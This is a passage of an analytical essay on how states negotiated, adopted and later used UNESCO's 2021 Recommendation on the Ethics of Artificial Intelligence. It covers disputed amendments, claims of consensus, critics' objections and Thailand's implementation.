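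Iran's proposal on companies with effects across borders was meant to cover businesses that operate internationally. Paragraph 61 requires the private sector to respect human rights, and the majority pointed out that the added words would have excluded companies whose effects stay within one country. In paragraph 38 the phrase does not narrow the rule, because it extends the call for transparency to systems "including those with extra-territorial impact". The majority also referred Iran to paragraph 120, under which developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that may have none.

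The dispute about "multi-stakeholder" was over who should share in making rules. Paragraph 33 recommends a multi-stakeholder approach to data protection. The term usually means involving companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Iran said it took its understanding of the term from the Tunis Agenda, which gives these groups separate roles and treats public policy on the internet as the sovereign right of states. On that reading, a government may consult the other groups but makes the decision itself. The other states did not adopt Iran's definition and refused its request to delete a reference to UNESCO's indicators for assessing a country's internet environment.

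Most of what Iran gained is in the preamble, which can influence how people interpret the Recommendation but does not set tasks for governments. The exceptions are the references in paragraphs 9 and 38.

### How proposals ended

Demands in the talks generally had one of four outcomes, though a few had more than one. In one, states changed the wording because a short addition, such as "on a voluntary basis", would satisfy a government without requiring the others to give up much.

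Delegates moved some material to the preamble or an annex, including the lists of earlier AI reports and frameworks. They wanted to keep these lists as a record of what the experts had used. Iran wanted them deleted because states had not agreed on their content.

Other proposals failed, but their sponsors had their concerns recorded. When states discussed teaching materials on AI ethics, they settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages" and assumed that this covered minority languages. Russia wanted a more explicit commitment than the majority did, and objected that leaving out "minority languages" might exclude the people who speak them.

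Finally, governments withdrew some amendments. Paragraph 25, which says that the use of AI must not exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim, had been in brackets since April. In June the states dropped their amendments to it and approved the original text. UNESCO's rapporteur does not describe those amendments or name their sponsors.

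## The adoption, Feinholz's account of the consensus, and its critics

The draft that the special committee approved in June went to UNESCO's General Conference, which met in Paris from 9 to 24 November 2021. Sixty-eight countries spoke about it, according to *第41回ユネスコ総会（結果報告）* (2022), the official report by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT). Forty-nine spoke about a recommendation on open science, which the conference adopted at the same session. Nearly all the speakers on AI welcomed the text, and many thought it would protect human rights and narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. Some asked for quick implementation and continued support for Africa.

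Russia obtained one more change, to the resolution, the short decision by which the conference adopts a text. The new wording made clear that UNESCO's recommendations are not legally binding. This added little, because Russia had already got the phrase "on a voluntary basis" into the Recommendation itself. Russia raised a similar objection in an education debate at the same session, where it opposed wording that made a declaration sound compulsory. The conference replaced "urges" with "invites", although France, Lithuania and Belgium had argued against weakening the declaration.

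The Recommendation itself passed without amendment. Some developing countries hoped for help in applying it, according to Japan's communications ministry, 総務省.

### What "adopted by 193 countries" means

Member States almost certainly adopted the Recommendation without a vote. UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they adopted it "by consensus", and MEXT's report mentions no vote on it, though it does mention the vote that gave Director-General Audrey Azoulay a second term at the same session. It is harder to tell whether any government made a formal statement of position, because MEXT's report condenses 68 speeches into one paragraph and describes only "nearly all" of them as welcoming.

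A simple majority would have been enough to adopt the Recommendation, so a government that disliked the text could have asked for a vote and would probably have lost. The consensus shows that no government thought asking for a vote was worthwhile, but some may not have supported every provision.

Some later descriptions go further. In her May 2024 essay *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA*, Feinholz wrote that the 193 countries adopted the Recommendation "entre la aclamación general" (amid general acclaim). This fairly describes the mood, but it differs from adoption by acclamation, a procedure in which delegates approve a text by applause. An opinion article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian describes the text as "adopted unanimously by all 194 member states", but UNESCO had 193 members in 2021. The figure of 194, which the Permanent Delegation of Germany to UNESCO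 also gives in its *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025), includes the United States, which rejoined in 2023 and had no part in the decision.

"Adopted by 193 countries" strictly means adopted by the body in which all 193 have a seat. Only about a third of them spoke in the November debate, but the reporting duties apply to every member.

Accounts differ on the date of adoption. The conference adopted the Recommendation on Tuesday 23 November, and Azoulay presented it to journalists in Paris two days later. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives Thursday, the day of the presentation, as the date of adoption.

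### Feinholz's explanation of the agreement

Feinholz presented the text to the World Intellectual Property Organization, another UN agency, in September 2021, after the talks had ended and two months before the adoption. Her slides listed "global scope" and "strong language" among the features that made the text unique. They also gave her shortest explanation of how countries with different values could agree on it: "Human rights are the basic common ground" (Feinholz).

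This was a change of emphasis from November 2020, when she said at the Internet Governance Forum that the draft treated ethics as a "dynamic basis" for judging AI and did not equate it with law or human rights. Governments then spent much of 2021 putting human rights law ahead of ethics, and her slides reflected the result.

They did not fully reflect it. On the same slide, Feinholz wrote that ethical frameworks "provide a response in cases where regulation does not or cannot exist", and she made the same point in 2024. This is a reasonable view of what ethics can do, but it was the experts' view, and in June states had removed the passage about unclear or missing law from the preamble. Agreement on human rights was also only partial, given the disputes over custom and over which protections counted as rights.

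The 2024 essay, in the magazine *Revista de la Universidad de México*, gives more detail on why UNESCO took on the task. By 2019, companies, governments and regional bodies had produced a patchwork of AI codes. Some put economic development first, others innovation or basic rights, and the organisations behind them had few members. Feinholz argued that the world needed global norms to harmonise these strategies, and that states chose UNESCO because it could set an ethical framework with worldwide reach. She was describing the thinking of 2019; two years later, the committee removed the word "harmonizing" from the draft's passage on AI law.

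She also defended the decision not to adopt a fixed definition of AI. She wrote that definitions change as the technology advances and depend on technical and even political factors, so UNESCO instead described what AI systems can do. This matches the adopted text, and it is one of the few points disputed by delegates that she mentions.

Her largest claim was that the Recommendation is the only such document truly drafted from ethics, with the perspectives of the global South and a worldwide scope. Good evidence supports the part about the South, including the regional balance of the expert group, the African experts' shared positions and the paragraph based on Ubuntu. The South had less success with demands that might have required concessions from other governments, such as Iran's demand about sanctions.

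In July 2025, at a session whose transcript is in Digital Watch, Feinholz defended UNESCO's method more generally. She argued that because people disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm, everyone a technology will affect should take part in the discussion. She included people who might not want to use the technology, and admitted that this is difficult with something as pervasive as AI.

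Her other two arguments were about the kind of document UNESCO writes. The first was that its instruments "continue to be relevant" because they deal with the ethical issues behind technologies and not with the technologies themselves, which change quickly. The second was that non-binding texts are useful because countries can adapt them. She said that some people think nobody will comply without a binding treaty, but that UNESCO's experience had been different.

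Feinholz does not describe the bargaining in any of these accounts. She explains what the agreement is based on, but not which governments objected, what they obtained or what the others gave up. This is unsurprising, since an international official has to work with all of those governments afterwards. But it leaves out much of the reason the text passed. Common values made an agreement easier to write, but governments also reached consensus more easily because accepting the text committed them to little. According to the report by UNESCO's rapporteur, governments that disliked a provision were repeatedly told that it was voluntary, and could have their concerns recorded.

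### How strong the language is

Radwan, the Egyptian adviser in the expert group, had warned in 2020 that the search for consensus dilutes global texts. The record of the talks only partly supports this. The text lost some of the experts' stronger provisions, such as the published index comparing countries, but gained others, such as the clause against social scoring and mass surveillance. Feinholz still called the language strong in September 2021, which was a fair description of some of it.

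Feinholz's summaries are sometimes stronger than the text. In the 2024 essay, she wrote that under the Recommendation the use of AI to surveil populations must be prohibited ("se debe prohibir"). The adopted clause uses only "should not" and does not direct governments to outlaw such surveillance. She also wrote that independent ethics officers must supervise AI systems in the private sector, but the Recommendation cannot require this of companies. The version of the UN News story that Global Issues republished as *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* similarly describes the text as "explicitly" banning social scoring and mass surveillance.

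Global Partners Digital, which had criticised the draft in April 2021, assessed the final text in August. It welcomed the firmer place now given to human rights, with ethics mostly supplementing them. Its main complaint was that the text did not define terms such as "ethical values", "quality of life" and "just" societies. The Recommendation lets people define quality of life for themselves, as long as their definition does not violate human rights. Other vague terms have no such condition, and the organisation feared that governments would interpret them in ways that conflict with their legal obligations.

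One answer is that paragraph 9 already requires any legislation promoting the text's values to comply with international law. That should prevent a government from citing a "just society" to excuse a law that breaches a treaty. The requirement helps less with policies that need no new law, or where governments dispute what the treaty requires. Feinholz's case for leaving AI undefined has a similar drawback. Open wording lasts longer and is easier to agree on, but it leaves each government to decide what it has agreed to.

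The organisation also repeated its earlier complaint that the rules on human oversight were too narrow. The wording that states had added about irreversible decisions partly addresses this. Feinholz gives a wrong diagnosis and an unjust sentence as examples of irreversible effects, which is a generous but plausible reading. Even on that reading, the wording leaves a gap, because a family that loses a welfare payment through an automated decision may get it back on appeal, which makes the decision reversible, but may have gone without food in the meantime. Under paragraph 38, the family could put its case only afterwards.

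### States that practise what the text rejects

The news agency IPS raised a more basic objection on 26 November 2021, that some countries that adopted the text are known to use AI for the kind of surveillance it rejects, often against minorities and dissidents, including writers and artists. IPS did not name the countries. UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" during the talks. When journalists asked what a non-binding agreement could achieve, the officials replied that states realised the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction. Azoulay called it an "important victory for multilateralism" and recalled that many people had thought it would be extremely hard or impossible for 193 states to find common ground.

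These replies explain why UNESCO wanted an agreement, but they don't address the inconsistency. If a government can accept the clause and keep its cameras, either the clause requires no change or the government does not think it applies. The second is possible because the text does not define mass surveillance.

A better defence, which the officials did not make in the IPS report, is that critics of a government's surveillance can now quote a standard that the government allowed to pass. Human rights campaigners have long used non-binding declarations this way, and it can work even where a government accepted the words cynically. But it works slowly, and it depends on critics in the country being able to speak safely, when they are often under surveillance themselves.

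### Whether it has kept up with the technology

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the adoption. Feinholz wrote that the Recommendation had considered the risks of generative AI, and that anticipating the technology had kept its principles from becoming obsolete. The Recommendation's broad description of AI systems does cover chatbots, as does its provision that people should know whether they are dealing with a machine. It is more doubtful that this amounts to anticipating the technology, since a sufficiently broad description will cover almost any later system.

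UNESCO's work suggests that principles about shared issues are not always enough. The agency later prepared a separate text on devices that record or alter brain activity, which Feinholz presented in the slides *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026). At the July 2025 session, she said that UNESCO was also working on quantum technology and synthetic biology, and asked the panel whether each new technology needed its own model of governance. Mira Wolf-Bauwens, a philosopher who had founded a research group on responsible quantum computing at IBM, preferred one set of principles for all of them, with adjustments for each. This approach would keep the part of Feinholz's argument about shared issues and spare governments from renegotiating the same principles every few years.

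### What governments have done with it

When the text was new, Azoulay said UNESCO would ask its members to report regularly on their progress. The most useful evidence would be how many have reported and how many have completed a readiness assessment. Feinholz's essay gives neither figure. She wrote in 2024 that more than fifty countries, about a quarter of the membership, were implementing the Recommendation, but did not explain what a country had to do to be counted.

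Thailand is a better-documented case. At the July 2025 session, Chaichana Mitrpant, who heads the government's Electronic Transactions Development Agency, called the Recommendation very clear, "almost instruction of what to do", but said that Thailand still had difficulty applying it to its own circumstances. The government had drafted an AI law about two years earlier. People who had suffered from fraud and defective systems supported the bill, while Thai developers objected that it would impose costs on a young industry. The government decided to wait.

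It set up a centre to monitor AI risks instead, with a panel of international advisers, and published guidelines on AI governance and later on generative AI. How these apply depends on the audience:

- The cabinet can order government agencies to follow guidelines, and Mitrpant's agency had proposed that it do so, but the work was still going on.
- In regulated industries, his agency works through the regulator. The central bank was drafting guidelines for banks.
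- Small businesses, which have no such regulator, get tools and workshops.

Mitrpant's slogan for this was "localized, customized, but not compromised". Thailand had just hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics, so he had reason to be polite about the Recommendation, but he spoke frankly about the stalled bill. His account supports Feinholz's claim that a non-binding text can be useful, since Thai officials used the Recommendation as a guide when they wrote their own rules. It also shows the limit of that usefulness. Nearly four years after the adoption, Thailand had guidelines but no AI law, mainly because the developers objected to the cost.

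Radwan had foreseen some of this, pointing out at the Internet Governance Forum that some countries lack the legal frameworks that ethical rules for AI would need, and that a government with a small education budget might have to take money from basic schooling to teach AI. Thailand, with a national AI committee and a specialised agency, was in a better position than many members.

Wolf-Bauwens was sceptical about companies. Colleagues at IBM told her in private interviews that they did not want to overstate what quantum computers could do, but she later heard the same people tell clients at conferences that the machines could solve their problems now. In the technology industry, she said, "ethics" usually means compliance with existing law. If she is right, the Recommendation will change most companies' behaviour only after a government or regulator turns it into rules, as Thailand's central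 bank was starting to do.

Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly of people citing the text. *Conference Results on National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation* (Pankova, 2023) reviews a Russian conference on putting it into practice, so even the country that objected most often has found a use for it. In June 2026, Latin American and Caribbean ministers held their third summit on the ethics of AI. A Globethics position paper (2026), which drew on 30 civil society and academic organisations from ten countries in the region and on some wider groups, cites the Recommendation as one of its points of reference. A May 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI policies describes UNESCO's text as working through "voluntary implementation". None of this shows that a government has changed its conduct.

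Similarly, UN News and Feinholz both cited the surveillance clause as a prohibition, but neither gave an example of a government that had ended a surveillance programme because of it. At a UNESCO panel in February 2026, Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO promoted the Recommendation for its calls for human oversight, non-discrimination and cultural diversity, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), which does not mention surveillance.

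The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026. It would then no longer have to report to the agency on the Recommendation.
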